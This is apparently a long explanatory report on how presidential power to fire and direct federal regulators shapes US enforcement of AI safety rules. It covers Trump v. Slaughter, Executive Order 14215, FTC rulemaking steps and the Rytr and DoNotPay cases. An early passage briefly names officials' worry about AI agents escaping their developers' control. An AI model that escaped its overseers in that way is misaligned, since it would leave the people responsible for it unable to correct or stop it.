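# Presidential control of regulators and technical staff in US AI policy, and its effect on the enforcement of AI safety rules

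## Which federal bodies make and enforce AI safety rules?

Several federal bodies share the work of regulating the safety of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in the United States, and no federal statute covers the whole subject. Some of these bodies apply older laws to AI companies, some test AI models with the companies' consent, and some attach conditions to government purchases. The president can dismiss nearly everyone who runs them, so how the rules work in practice depends partly on how a president uses that power.

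Most of the concern is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build the best-known ones. Officials worry mainly about people using them for cyberattacks or to make biological and chemical weapons, and more recently about AI agents escaping their developers' control.

### Departments, commissions and White House offices

Executive departments, such as Commerce, Defense and the Treasury, are large units that carry out federal law, each under a secretary. The president chooses each secretary, subject to Senate confirmation, and can dismiss them for any reason. Much of the federal work on AI is done several levels below the secretary. The Commerce Department, for instance, contains the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls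 exports.

An independent regulatory commission is led by several members whom Congress meant to protect from dismissal over policy. The most important one for AI is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. It has five seats with seven-year terms, and the president chooses which member will be chair. Congress gave the commissioners for-cause removal protection, a statutory rule that an official may be removed only for stated reasons such as neglect of duty or malfeasance. Dozens of agencies have similar provisions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The FTC's protection lost its force on June 29, 2026, when six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that the president may dismiss its commissioners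 at will. Their reasoning is close to the unitary executive theory, the view that the Constitution gives the president control over everyone who exercises executive power.

Offices inside the White House mostly advise and coordinate, as the Office of the National Cyber Director does for cybersecurity. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) examines agencies' draft rules before they take effect and can send them back, a step that officials call OIRA review. Neither office can fine an AI company or refuse it a license, but both can shape the decisions of agencies that have those powers.

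All these bodies have both political appointees and career staff. Political appointees are chosen by the president or the president's team and normally leave when the president does. Career staff are civil servants who are hired on merit and normally stay when the president changes. Department secretaries, FTC commissioners and the director of NIST are political appointees. The engineers who test models and the lawyers who build cases against companies are mostly career staff.

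### What counts as a federal AI safety rule

Consumer protection law is the broadest tool. The FTC Act bans deceptive practices, so a company that advertises a safeguard its model lacks could violate it. The Act also bans unfair practices, which it defines as those likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits. The FTC can demand documents and testimony, bring a case before its own judges or sue in federal court. Many cases end in a consent order, a binding settlement in which the company accepts certain duties. If the company breaches them, the FTC can seek civil penalties, which it often cannot do for a first offense. The law is still an awkward fit for AI safety, because it protects consumers from harmful or dishonest business conduct, which is a different problem from a model that might help a stranger attack a power grid.

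Export controls reach further into a company's affairs. The Bureau of Industry and Security can require a license before a firm sends sensitive technology abroad, usually through a general rule. The Commerce Department can also impose a license requirement on a single company by sending it an is-informed letter. In June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter that put export controls on Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Axios, in *Inside the White House's AI power center*, described the effect as a licensing regime that could eventually extend to other AI companies.

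Purchasing conditions bind only firms that want federal business, but a large AI developer can find that business hard to give up. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, can write terms of use into its contracts. The government can also find that a supplier endangers national security systems. This finding, called a supply-chain-risk designation, can bar the firm from defense work. On the civilian side, NIST has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, to support AI testing before agencies buy it.

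NIST's technical standards have force only when a statute, a contract or a court refers to them. One current example of these standards is a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using a model. NIST is taking public comments on the draft until February 22, 2027.

Most federal work on frontier models is done through voluntary agreements. The White House has encouraged them by executive order, a written presidential instruction to federal agencies that a later president can revoke without Congress. The main order is *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which Trump signed on June 2. It provides for a scheme in which a developer may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's electronic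 intelligence agency, decides which models have strong enough hacking abilities to qualify, based on classified tests. A developer that declines to take part breaks no rule, and the order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing. Its compulsory parts concern the government's own computer systems.

Two analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, doubted in *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* that the June order would change much. They noted that most large developers already had testing agreements with the Commerce Department, and that an earlier draft had allowed the government 90 days of access instead of 30. A safety accord that several companies signed at the White House in September is looser still. It is one page long and has no penalties or timeline, according to Stan (2026) in *Trump names four officials to lead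 his Super Intelligence Force*; Microsoft and Amazon attended but did not sign. The accord is deliberately loose, and at the same event the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

New York and California have gone further by passing laws on frontier models, as the law firm Pillsbury pointed out in June. Congress could preempt those laws, meaning override them with federal law, without setting an equally strict federal rule.

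### Who can compel what

The table lists the federal bodies that matter most. Its second column covers only what each can require of an AI company.

| Body | What it can compel | Who heads it (2026) | Who can dismiss the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission | Documents and testimony; changes in business conduct, through its own orders or a court; penalties in some cases | Andrew Ferguson, chairman | The president, at will since June 2026 |
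| NIST (Commerce) | Nothing | Arvind Raman, director | The president |
| CAISI, the AI testing center (inside NIST) | Nothing | Raman, as acting director | The commerce secretary can end the acting role; the president can dismiss Raman from NIST |
| Bureau of Industry and Security (Commerce) | Export licenses; penalties for exporting without one | An under secretary, who reports to Howard Lutnick | The president |
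| National Security Agency (Defense) | Nothing under the June 2026 order, though its director decides which models the voluntary scheme covers | A director, who reports to the defense secretary | The president |
| Defense Department | Contract terms from firms that want its business; exclusion of suppliers it finds to be a risk | Pete Hegseth, secretary (as of June) | The president |
| Office of the National Cyber Director (White House) | Nothing | Jay Clayton, interim; Kirsten Davies awaits Senate confirmation | The president |

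The names in the third column go out of date quickly. In June, Axios described the cyber director, Sean Cairncross, as a rival of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent for influence over AI policy. In November, Trump replaced Cairncross with Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer (DiMolfetta 2026, *Pentagon CIO replaces White House cyber director Sean Cairncross in major shakeup*). Days later, Clayton, the intelligence director, also took on the cyber office until the Senate acts (DiMolfetta 2026, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*).

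Formal responsibilities also don't fully show who makes decisions. Axios found that Amazon took its safety concerns about Anthropic to Bessent, who has no direct oversight of AI testing.

### The testing center

The Biden administration set up CAISI as the U.S. AI Safety Institute after a 2023 executive order. The Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026, after Trump signed an order, announced in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". All three names refer to the same center, and CAISI is the most convenient.

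CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what the models can do without them, but they do this by agreement. The tasks listed on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page are evaluations, guidelines, coordination and voluntary standards, with no power to delay a release or require a fix. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, contrasts this with car safety, where the federal agency that runs crash tests also sets standards that carmakers must meet.

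The same story called CAISI "an independent division of the Commerce Department", which is a fair description of custom but would mislead as a description of law. The center's scientists have generally been left to reach their own technical findings. But the center has been part of Commerce from the start (NIST, 2024), and no statute gives its director a fixed term or protection from dismissal. NIST wrote in May that CAISI had renegotiated its agreements with developers to reflect directives from the secretary of commerce.

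### Four kinds of control

People who argue about "political control" of AI oversight often mean different things by it, and four of them are worth keeping apart.

The president now has full power to dismiss the heads of the bodies in the table, but less direct power over lower-ranking officials. The Congressional Research Service explains that whoever appoints an official can generally also remove that official, unless a statute provides otherwise. The Supreme Court has not settled whether a president can remove an official without going through the department head. In practice, a president can usually tell the department head to dismiss the official, and replace a department head who refuses.

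The power to direct is the power to tell officials what to do while they remain in their posts. For example, on November 15, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a binding rule on remote access to advanced AI chips. Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy. The bureau, which belongs to neither, supplied the legal authority for a rule whose content came from officials elsewhere.

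The White House can also direct agencies informally. Two former officials told the Associated Press that it had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. In October, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI, led by Clayton, Ferguson, the Pentagon's technology chief Emil Michael and the government's personnel director Scott Kupor. Stan notes that the force has no statutory authority or budget and answers to Trump and the White House chief of staff. Stan also notes that Ferguson's FTC is investigating two of the companies the force deals with.

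Congress sets agency budgets, but the administration proposes them and hires the staff, which gives it a less visible kind of power over enforcement. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to the Associated Press. An agency that loses the people who know how to build a case may enforce very little, even if it keeps all its legal powers.

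A federal body has power over companies if it can make them do something they otherwise would not, through a license, a contract, an investigation or a court order. The White House can direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), fund it and replace its head, but this gives it no power over Anthropic or OpenAI, because CAISI has no such power itself. Control of the Federal Trade Commission or the Bureau of Industry and Security, which regulates exports, gives the White House far more power over companies, though they can still go to court.

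### Consistent and durable

To be consistent, federal officials should make the same demands of two developers whose models pose the same danger, even if one is on better terms with the White House. Unequal treatment does not prove inconsistency, since the models or the companies' conduct may differ in ways that matter. Outsiders often cannot tell whether they do. The test is classified under the June 2026 order, so nobody outside the government can check whether two models with similar scores got similar treatment.

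Federal AI oversight only partly survived the last change of president. Biden's 2023 order imposed testing and reporting requirements on AI developers, and Trump revoked it in January 2025, according to the law firm Linklaters. The testing center that grew out of the order still exists, with a new name and different priorities, but without the requirements that gave it much of its purpose.

A rule can be durable without being applied consistently, or the reverse. The FTC Act has been in force since 1914, but successive chairs have used it against very different targets. An executive order requiring the same tests of every developer would be consistent, but the next president could revoke it on the first day in office.

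## Can the president fire and direct the heads of independent regulators?

After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can fire members of the FTC for any reason, and probably members of most other commissions that regulate private companies. Before that ruling, the president could fire them only for specific reasons, at least on paper. The power to direct commissioners mostly follows from the power to fire them, since someone who can lose a job for refusing an instruction will usually follow it. But Trump also claimed the power to direct them separately, in a February 2025 executive order, sixteen months before the ruling.

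The Constitution sets out how presidents appoint senior officials and how Congress can impeach them, but it has no clause on firing them. Judges have therefore inferred several different rules over the past century.

### From a postmaster to the consumer bureau

The first major case was *Myers v. United States* (1926). An 1876 statute required the president to get the Senate's consent before removing a postmaster. Woodrow Wilson fired Frank Myers, the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without that consent, and Myers sued for back pay. Chief Justice William Howard Taft, a former president, held that Wilson had not needed it. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's later account in *Slaughter*, Taft reasoned that presidents cannot carry out the laws alone, so they must choose people to act for them and be able to remove "those for whom he can not continue to be responsible". That reasoning covers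 far more than postmasters, but how much of it was binding law was disputed for a century, because the statute in *Myers* gave the Senate a share in dismissals and did not list acceptable reasons for them.

Nine years later the Court considered a statute that did list reasons for removal. Franklin Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a conservative member of the FTC, in a one-line letter that gave no cause, although the FTC Act allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Humphrey died soon afterwards, and the executor of his estate sued for his pay. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935) the justices ruled unanimously against Roosevelt. Justice George Sutherland described the FTC as a body that wrote reports for Congress and advised courts. He wrote that its work was "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial", so its members exercised no part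 of the executive power and *Myers* did not apply to them. That description was strained even then, because the FTC could already investigate companies and bring charges against them. But the ruling gave Congress a model, which it copied dozens of times.

In *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), the Court let Congress protect an independent counsel, a prosecutor who investigated senior officials, from being fired at will. It stopped relying on the "quasi" categories and asked instead whether the protection kept the president from doing the job. The justices also conceded in a footnote that the FTC's 1935 powers would now be considered executive, at least to some degree. Chief Justice John Roberts takes the footnote as proof that *Humphrey's* failed its own test. Justice Sonia Sotomayor reads the case as extending *Humphrey's* to an official who plainly exercised executive power. Both readings have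 some support, because *Morrison* replaced the original reason for the rule with a new one.

By 2020 the Court had turned against removal protection. That year, in *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, it held that Congress could not protect the bureau's single director from being fired at will. It announced a general rule that the president may remove executive officials at will, with exceptions for lower-ranking officers with limited duties and for expert commissions with several members. Roberts, in a passage that Justices Samuel Alito and Brett Kavanaugh joined, suggested that Congress could fix the problem by turning the bureau into a commission. Six years later all three voted to end removal protection for the members of a commission of that kind.

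### The dismissals of March 2025

When Trump returned to office in January 2025, the FTC had three Democrats and two Republicans. He made one of the Republicans, Andrew Ferguson, the chair. The previous chair, Lina Khan, left a few weeks later, as outgoing chairs usually do, and the commission was then split two to two. In March, while the Senate was considering his nominee for the empty seat, Trump fired the two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse either of neglect or misconduct. Trump had first nominated Slaughter himself in 2018, and the Senate had confirmed her unanimously.

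Trump's dismissals at the FTC removed the minority, which could see the staff's work and object to it in public. He did not need the dismissals to win votes there, because Republicans would have had a majority once the Senate confirmed the nominee.

Slaughter sued. Bedoya joined the suit but later resigned. A district judge ordered Slaughter's reinstatement, and an appeals panel refused to suspend the order because *Humphrey's* had settled the question. The Supreme Court suspended it on September 22, 2025, by six votes to three and without giving reasons (Dwyer, 2025, *Supreme Court allows Trump firing of FTC commissioner*). The justices heard the case that December. When they ruled in June 2026, again by six to three, two of the FTC's five seats were filled.

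### The majority's argument and the dissent's

Roberts wrote the opinion. Alito, Kavanaugh and Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined all of it, and Justice Clarence Thomas joined all but the passage that left room for exceptions. Most of its 36 pages are history. Without the history, the argument in *Slaughter* runs roughly like this:

1. The Constitution gives the whole executive power to one president.
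2. That power includes dismissing, at will, anyone who exercises part of it, and Congress cannot limit a power that the Constitution itself gives.
3. Members of the FTC exercise executive power.
4. Therefore Congress cannot protect them from dismissal at will.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Short accounts of the case tend to omit the second premise, even though most of the disagreement is about it.

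On the first premise, Roberts argues that the framers preferred a single president to a council because voters can tell whom to blame when one person is in charge. Sotomayor, writing also for Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, accepts that there is only one president but denies that this entails the power to fire officials at will. Her strongest evidence comes from Alexander Hamilton, who argued for a single executive in *The Federalist*, the essays that promoted the Constitution. In the same series, he wrote that the Senate's consent would be necessary "to displace as well as to appoint" officials. Roberts replies that "displace" may have meant "replace", and that by 1793 Hamilton treated removal as the president's power. Roberts may be right, but Hamilton's eventual agreement with him does not show that having a single president determines who can fire officials.

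The second premise depends heavily on what the First Congress did in 1789, when it created a Department of Foreign Affairs. A draft of the bill described the department's head as "removable by the President". James Madison and his allies came to worry that those words implied Congress was granting the power. They had the House delete them and add a clause about who would keep the department's papers once the president had removed the secretary. Roberts concludes that Congress recognized removal as a power the Constitution gives presidents, one that Congress can no more restrict than it can restrict pardons.

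Sotomayor thinks the House decided only that a president can fire a department head without the Senate's consent. Nobody voted on whether Congress could list the permitted reasons for firing one. She cites the legal scholar Saikrishna Prakash, who is generally sympathetic to broad presidential power but agrees with her on this point. She also notes that Parliament often restricted the English king's power to dismiss officials, which makes it odd to suppose that "executive power" in 1787 meant an unlimited right to dismiss them. The comparison with pardons is weak because the Constitution names the pardon power but not a removal power.

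The dissent seems to have the stronger argument about the history of 1789. The majority's argument from the structure of the government is better than its historical one. If a commissioner can use federal power against the president's wishes, and the president can't fire the commissioner, then voters who dislike the result have nobody to vote out. Sotomayor answers that the Constitution also allows for continuity and impartiality, and that Congress and the president should balance these values by passing laws. How convincing this is probably depends on how much one trusts Congress to balance them well. Roberts, who doesn't trust it much, writes that on Sotomayor's view Congress could take over most of the executive branch, including the Commerce Department. She replies that nothing like this happened in the ninety years that *Humphrey's* stood.

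The third premise is less open to dispute. The FTC enforces about 80 statutes, writes rules with the force of law, judges cases in-house and sues companies for penalties. Roberts calls this executive power, "no ifs, ands, or quasis about it", and Slaughter did not claim otherwise. According to NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump’s Power Over Independent Agencies*, government lawyers argued that the modern FTC had outgrown the commission of 1935. Sotomayor points out that the 1935 commission could already investigate companies, make rules and bring cases. She is right, but this weakens the government's argument more than Roberts's, because he thinks the commission was exercising executive power in 1935 too.

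The dissent also makes an argument that does not depend on eighteenth-century history, which is that even a mistaken precedent can deserve to stand if enough people have relied on it. Sotomayor writes that Congress gave commissions broad powers on the understanding that presidents would not fully control them, and that presidents now have those powers without the limits. Roberts answers that Congress had no right to rely on a rule that increased its own power at the president's expense. Kagan joined the dissent, but Roberts quotes a 2001 article she wrote as a law professor, in which she observed that insulating agencies from the president tends to strengthen Congress's hold on them.

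Gorsuch agreed with Roberts but wrote separately, and part of his opinion resembles an argument for the other side. He argued that commissions can make laws and judge disputes as well as enforce the law, and that the president now controls all of these powers at once. A company out of favor with the White House might survive one agency's investigation and then face a hostile rule from a second agency and a prosecution from a third. Congress could take the powers back, but a president would probably veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Gorsuch would rather have the courts limit how much lawmaking power Congress can hand over. One of his examples of an overly broad grant is the FTC's authority over "unfair or deceptive" practices, which is also the main legal basis for any FTC rule on AI.

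The removal protection that the ruling took away had a narrow effect. It let a commissioner refuse an instruction about a particular company without losing their job, but it never kept FTC policy the same from one administration to the next. Sotomayor notes that the FTC's priorities changed from Bush to Obama to Trump to Biden while the protection was in force, because presidents chose the chair and influenced the budget. She offers this as evidence that protected commissions still answered to elected presidents.

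### Why the Federal Reserve is different

The Supreme Court made the one clear exception so far in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), released the same day. Lisa Cook is a governor of the Federal Reserve, the central bank. Governors serve fourteen-year terms, and the president can remove them only "for cause". Trump tried to fire her in August 2025 over allegations that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. She sued, denying that the allegations were a valid cause.

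The Court voted five to four to let Cook stay in her post while the case continues. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the Court ruled that courts can review whether a president had cause to fire a governor, though the government had argued they could not. Courts can also keep the governor in office during that review. The Court ruled that Cook was entitled to notice of the charges and a chance to answer them, though perhaps only in writing. It rejected the government's argument that the president's social media posts were sufficient notice, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Allows Federal Reserve Governor To Remain In Office*. The justices did not decide whether the alleged fraud would justify firing her, which will depend on how serious it was and how closely it relates to her duties.

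They also upheld the for-cause protection itself, which the government had not challenged. Roberts again relied on history. The First Congress created a national bank whose directors answered only to private shareholders, and a later Congress created a second one in 1816. He took this as evidence that the founders wanted to keep monetary policy away from politicians, and he treated the Federal Reserve as a successor to those banks.

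Only Roberts and Kavanaugh were in the majority in both cases. Barrett, who had joined *Slaughter* in full, saw "serious tension" between the two decisions and thought the Court should have left the question for a later case. Sotomayor, who voted for Cook, pointed out in her *Slaughter* dissent that the Federal Reserve can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million a day, which looks as executive as anything the FTC does. If both bodies punish companies but only one can have members protected from removal, the difference has to come from the Federal Reserve's history. The Congressional Research Service suggests that courts may now look for founding-era parallels when they judge other removal protections. Such a parallel would be hard to find for a commission that licensed frontier AI models.

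### What the ruling leaves open

*Slaughter* formally concerns only the FTC, but its reasoning applies to any commission that makes rules for private parties, judges them or takes them to court. The Congressional Research Service considers the protections against removal at dozens of agencies to be on "precarious legal footing". Before the ruling, Trump had fired Democratic members of other commissions, including ones that deal with workplace discrimination and unsafe products, as Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reported. Members of at least eight agencies had sued over their removal.

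It is less clear whether the president can fire adjudicators. Roberts set aside the Tax Court and the Court of Federal Claims, which are specialized tribunals outside the ordinary judiciary, because nobody had argued about them. He gave no principle for treating them differently, and Sotomayor doubts one exists, since the Court has elsewhere described judging by executive agencies as an exercise of executive power. The same uncertainty applies to the administrative law judges who hear cases inside agencies. If a president could fire them at will, a company in a dispute with the White House would have reason to worry about an in-house trial.

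Lower-level staff are the largest group whose protection from removal is in doubt. Decisions going back to 1886 allow Congress to protect officers whom a department head appoints, and the Court did not overrule them. But Roberts quoted Madison's description of a chain of dependence from the president down to "the lowest officers", and at oral argument the government did not deny that its reasoning also applied to them. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the Court had used "extraordinarily broad" language and mentioned no exception for civil service protections. The justices may have seen no threat to career staff, or they may have preferred to leave the question for later.

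Bodies that only gather information may be safer from presidential control. Roberts accepted that Congress can create independent agencies to help with its own work, and he contrasted powers "of an investigative and informative nature" with the power to sue. An office that tested AI models and reported to Congress might qualify as such an agency. CAISI does not appear to qualify, because it is part of the Commerce Department.

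### Direction without dismissal

Trump signed Executive Order 14215 on February 18, 2025, a month before he fired Slaughter. The opening section of *Executive Order 14215—Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (White House, 2025) is based on the theory that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so everyone else who uses it remains under the president's "ongoing supervision and control". The Court later adopted the same theory. According to Manes's *Executive Order on ‘Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies’* (2025), Trump complained that earlier presidents had let independent agencies work with minimal supervision.

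The best-known part of the order requires all agencies, expressly including the independent ones, to submit every significant proposed and final rule to OIRA, the White House office that reviews draft rules, before publication (Federal Register, 2025). Presidents have used this review on executive departments for decades, but before the order they had mostly left the independent commissions out.

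Executive Order 14215 requires commissions to align their spending and priorities, as well as their rules and legal interpretations, with the White House, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Issues Executive Order Asserting Greater Control Over Independent Agencies* (2025). The director of the Office of Management and Budget, which prepares the president's budget, sets performance standards and objectives for the heads of independent agencies and reports to the president on how they are doing, according to George Mason University's *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies, Executive Order 14215* (2025). A summary by BillTrack50, a legislation-tracking service, adds that chairs must consult the White House policy councils and that each agency must have a White House liaison. The order partly exempts the Federal Reserve.

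*EO 14215* (Trump, 2025) made the president's and the attorney general's interpretations of law authoritative for the whole executive branch, and barred employees from advancing any interpretation that contradicts them. This is the order's least noticed part, but it may matter most to a commission's lawyers. Judges can still disagree with the attorney general, but only in cases that someone has brought, and FTC staff cannot bring a case on a legal theory that the attorney general has rejected.

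Before June 2026, a commissioner could have ignored all this and, if fired, argued in court that *Humphrey's* protected them, but that argument is no longer available. Even if a later president revoked the order, they could still fire commissioners and direct them by phone.

### A draft AI rule, step by step

Suppose FTC staff want a rule on advertised safeguards. Any developer that tells customers its model refuses to help with cyberattacks would have to keep test results that support the claim and show them to the FTC on request. This rule would be subject to the controls in the executive order and the *Slaughter* decision.

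1. **Staff proposal.** FTC lawyers and technologists ask the chair for time and money to develop the idea. The White House can stop it here without mentioning it. If the chair's objectives for the year favor rapid AI development, and the budget office will be grading the results, the chair has good reason to assign the staff to something else. Outsiders would probably never learn that the proposal existed.

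2. **Legal basis.** The staff argue that an untested safety claim is a deceptive practice under the FTC Act. If the attorney general has taken the view that the Act does not cover claims about model safety, they have to drop the argument or find a narrower one.

3. **Consultation.** The chair discusses the draft with the White House policy councils. Officials there may hear from AI companies too, and can ask for changes before any other commissioner has voted. They might want to exempt small developers, say, or accept a company's own summary in place of the test results.

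4. **The commissioners' vote.** A majority must approve the proposal. The president can replace the chair, a power that predates *Slaughter*, and can now also fire a commissioner who intends to vote the wrong way. On a commission with two members, one dismissal can decide the matter.

5. **First OIRA review.** The FTC cannot publish the proposal until OIRA has reviewed it. OIRA can ask for revisions or send the draft back. A rule that affects every large AI developer would almost certainly count as significant, so the FTC could not easily avoid this step.

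6. **Publication and comment.** The FTC publishes the proposal in the Federal Register, and companies, researchers and state officials send in comments. White House control is weakest at this stage, because the text is public and anyone can see what changes afterwards. The president can still tell the chair to let the proposal lapse.

7. **The final rule.** Staff revise the text in light of the comments, the commissioners vote again and OIRA reviews it again. If a new president has taken office in the meantime, the rule may well die here. Trump named a new FTC chair on his first day in 2025, and his successor will also be able to fire every commissioner he leaves behind.

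8. **Final publication.** The rule appears in the Federal Register and binds developers from its effective date. After that the White House cannot simply withdraw it. The FTC would have to go through another rulemaking to repeal it, and companies or advocacy groups could challenge the repeal in court.

The same controls would help a president who wanted the rule. The White House could make it an objective for the chair, supply a favorable legal interpretation, hurry it through OIRA and fire any commissioner who held it up. Presidential control therefore does not always weaken AI rules, but it does favor inaction, because a rule needs agreement at every step, can be blocked at almost any of them, and must then survive in court. A president who opposes an existing rule also does not need to repeal it, since the FTC can leave it on the books and bring no cases.

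## How does White House control change the FTC's AI cases?

Since January 2025 the FTC has kept suing companies that exaggerate what their AI products can do, much as it did under Biden. White House direction is easier to see in the FTC's decision to cancel an earlier AI settlement and in its draft policy against state AI laws. It is harder to tell whether White House direction also explains the investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic that began in summer 2026.

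### From investigation to consent order

An FTC case starts with a confidential investigation by staff lawyers, who may be responding to complaints, press reports or a request from the chair. If they want documents that a company won't volunteer, they draft a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena that can also require written answers or testimony. One commissioner signs it, under a resolution the commission has already passed. In November 2023 the commission passed a resolution that covers AI products for ten years, so a chair who wants to investigate an AI developer may not need a new vote. The company can ask the commission to narrow or cancel the demand. If the company refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal judge to order it to.

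Staff who think they have a case recommend a complaint, and the commissioners vote on whether there is "reason to believe" that the company broke the law. A majority can then authorize a case, but many companies settle first. If a company settles, the commissioners publish the proposed consent order for 30 days of public comment and vote again. The order usually lasts twenty years, and each breach can cost the company more than $50,000.

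The commissioners can change or cancel an order that the FTC issued if the facts or the law have changed, or if they decide that the public interest requires it. The company normally gets 30 days to respond, but it can waive that right. The commissioners don't need a court's approval for these changes, but a judge must approve changes to an order that a federal court issued, so settlements in that form are harder to undo.

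The president has no formal role in FTC cases. OIRA reviews rules but not lawsuits, so the White House influences cases mainly through the chair, whom the president can replace, and through the legal interpretations that Executive Order 14215 made binding on staff. An investigation, unlike a rule, needs only one signature, and it costs a company money and takes up its executives' time even if the FTC never finds a violation. The chair can also let it lapse without explanation. Investigations therefore suit a president who wants leverage over a particular firm, as well as one who wants the law enforced quickly.

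### Why promises are easier to police than capabilities

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive practices and sets a different test for each. To prove deception, the FTC must show that a company's claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers and that it mattered to their choices. It does not have to show that anyone suffered harm or that the company meant to mislead. If a developer advertised that its model refuses to help write malicious software, but its own tests found that the model complied a third of the time, the FTC would need little more than the advertisement and the test results to prove deception.

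If the developer makes no such claim and releases the same model, the FTC would have to argue that the release was unfair, which is much harder. It would have to prove likely injury and weigh it against the model's benefits. The injury depends on a criminal choosing to use the model, and the victims may never have been the developer's customers. The same ability to find software flaws helps both attackers and the programmers who repair them. It is also difficult to present a catastrophe that has never happened as "likely". As a result, a developer that promises little about safety faces less legal risk under section 5 than one that promises a lot.

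The advocacy group Free Press (2026) pointed out in comments to the FTC that the agency's recent AI cases involved deceptive claims about AI.

### The 2024 sweep and the Rytr order

In September 2024, under chair Lina Khan, the FTC announced five cases together as Operation AI Comply. Three concerned deceptive business opportunities, which FTC staff called "oldies", according to the law firm Reed Smith. The fourth was against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" and agreed to pay $193,000.

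The fifth case, against a small company, Rytr, divided the commissioners. Rytr sold an AI writing service with a feature that drafted customer reviews. The Democratic majority alleged that the feature gave Rytr's customers the means to deceive the public, and that offering it was an unfair practice. Rytr settled and accepted a ban on offering any service that generates reviews or testimonials. The two Republicans, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented.

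In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House instructed the FTC to review all its final orders and seek to modify or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". The FTC canceled the Rytr order on December 22, 2025. This was its first action under the plan, according to Inside Privacy, a blog of the law firm Covington. By then the only commissioners were Ferguson, who was chairman, and Mark Meador, both Republicans, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025).

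In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the two commissioners accepted that a supplier can be liable when its customers deceive people. They found that courts or the FTC had recognized this liability when the supplier wrote the deceptive material itself, sold something inherently deceptive, or knew, or had reason to know, that its customers would use the product to break the law. They concluded that the complaint against Rytr described none of these situations. The service had honest uses, such as drafting a review for the customer to edit, and the complaint did not allege that anyone had published a false review. They rejected the unfairness claim on similar grounds, finding that the complaint identified no likely injury and dismissed the product's benefits without evidence.

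The 2024 majority's strongest evidence was that some subscribers had generated hundreds or even thousands of reviews, far more than most people would write about their own purchases. Ferguson and Meador replied that the complaint never alleged that Rytr knew of any unlawful use. That is a reasonable legal position, but it is unusual to cancel a settlement on such grounds when the company had agreed to it. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*, described the episode as a sign that the FTC will want evidence of consumer harm before it alleges unfairness.

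The Action Plan gave the FTC a reason to reopen a settled case, and the commissioners cited it in their opening paragraphs. But the White House did not simply dictate the result, because Ferguson had made the main legal argument in his dissent ten months before the plan existed. The commissioners' argument about innovation also depended on that legal argument. They reasoned that the order was an undue burden because Rytr had broken no law, and did not say what they would do with an order that corrected a violation but slowed a company down. The procedure did little to test their reasoning, since only Rytr had a right to respond and it was happy to be free of the ban.

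Ferguson and Meador cited the DoNotPay settlement as the kind of enforcement they would continue, and the FTC has continued it. In 2025 the agency settled with Workado, which had advertised its AI-text detector as 98 percent accurate, although the FTC said a test had found it only 53 percent accurate. The FTC also sued Air AI over claims that its product could replace human customer service staff.

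The change of administration had little effect on FTC cases about false product claims, but a large effect on cases about tools that customers might misuse. A frontier model that helps a customer attack a hospital's computers is more like Rytr's review writer than DoNotPay's robot lawyer, because it has many legitimate uses and the customer commits the crime. Under the reasoning in the Rytr order, the developer would be liable mainly if it knew, or had reason to know, what the customer was doing.

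### Companion chatbots

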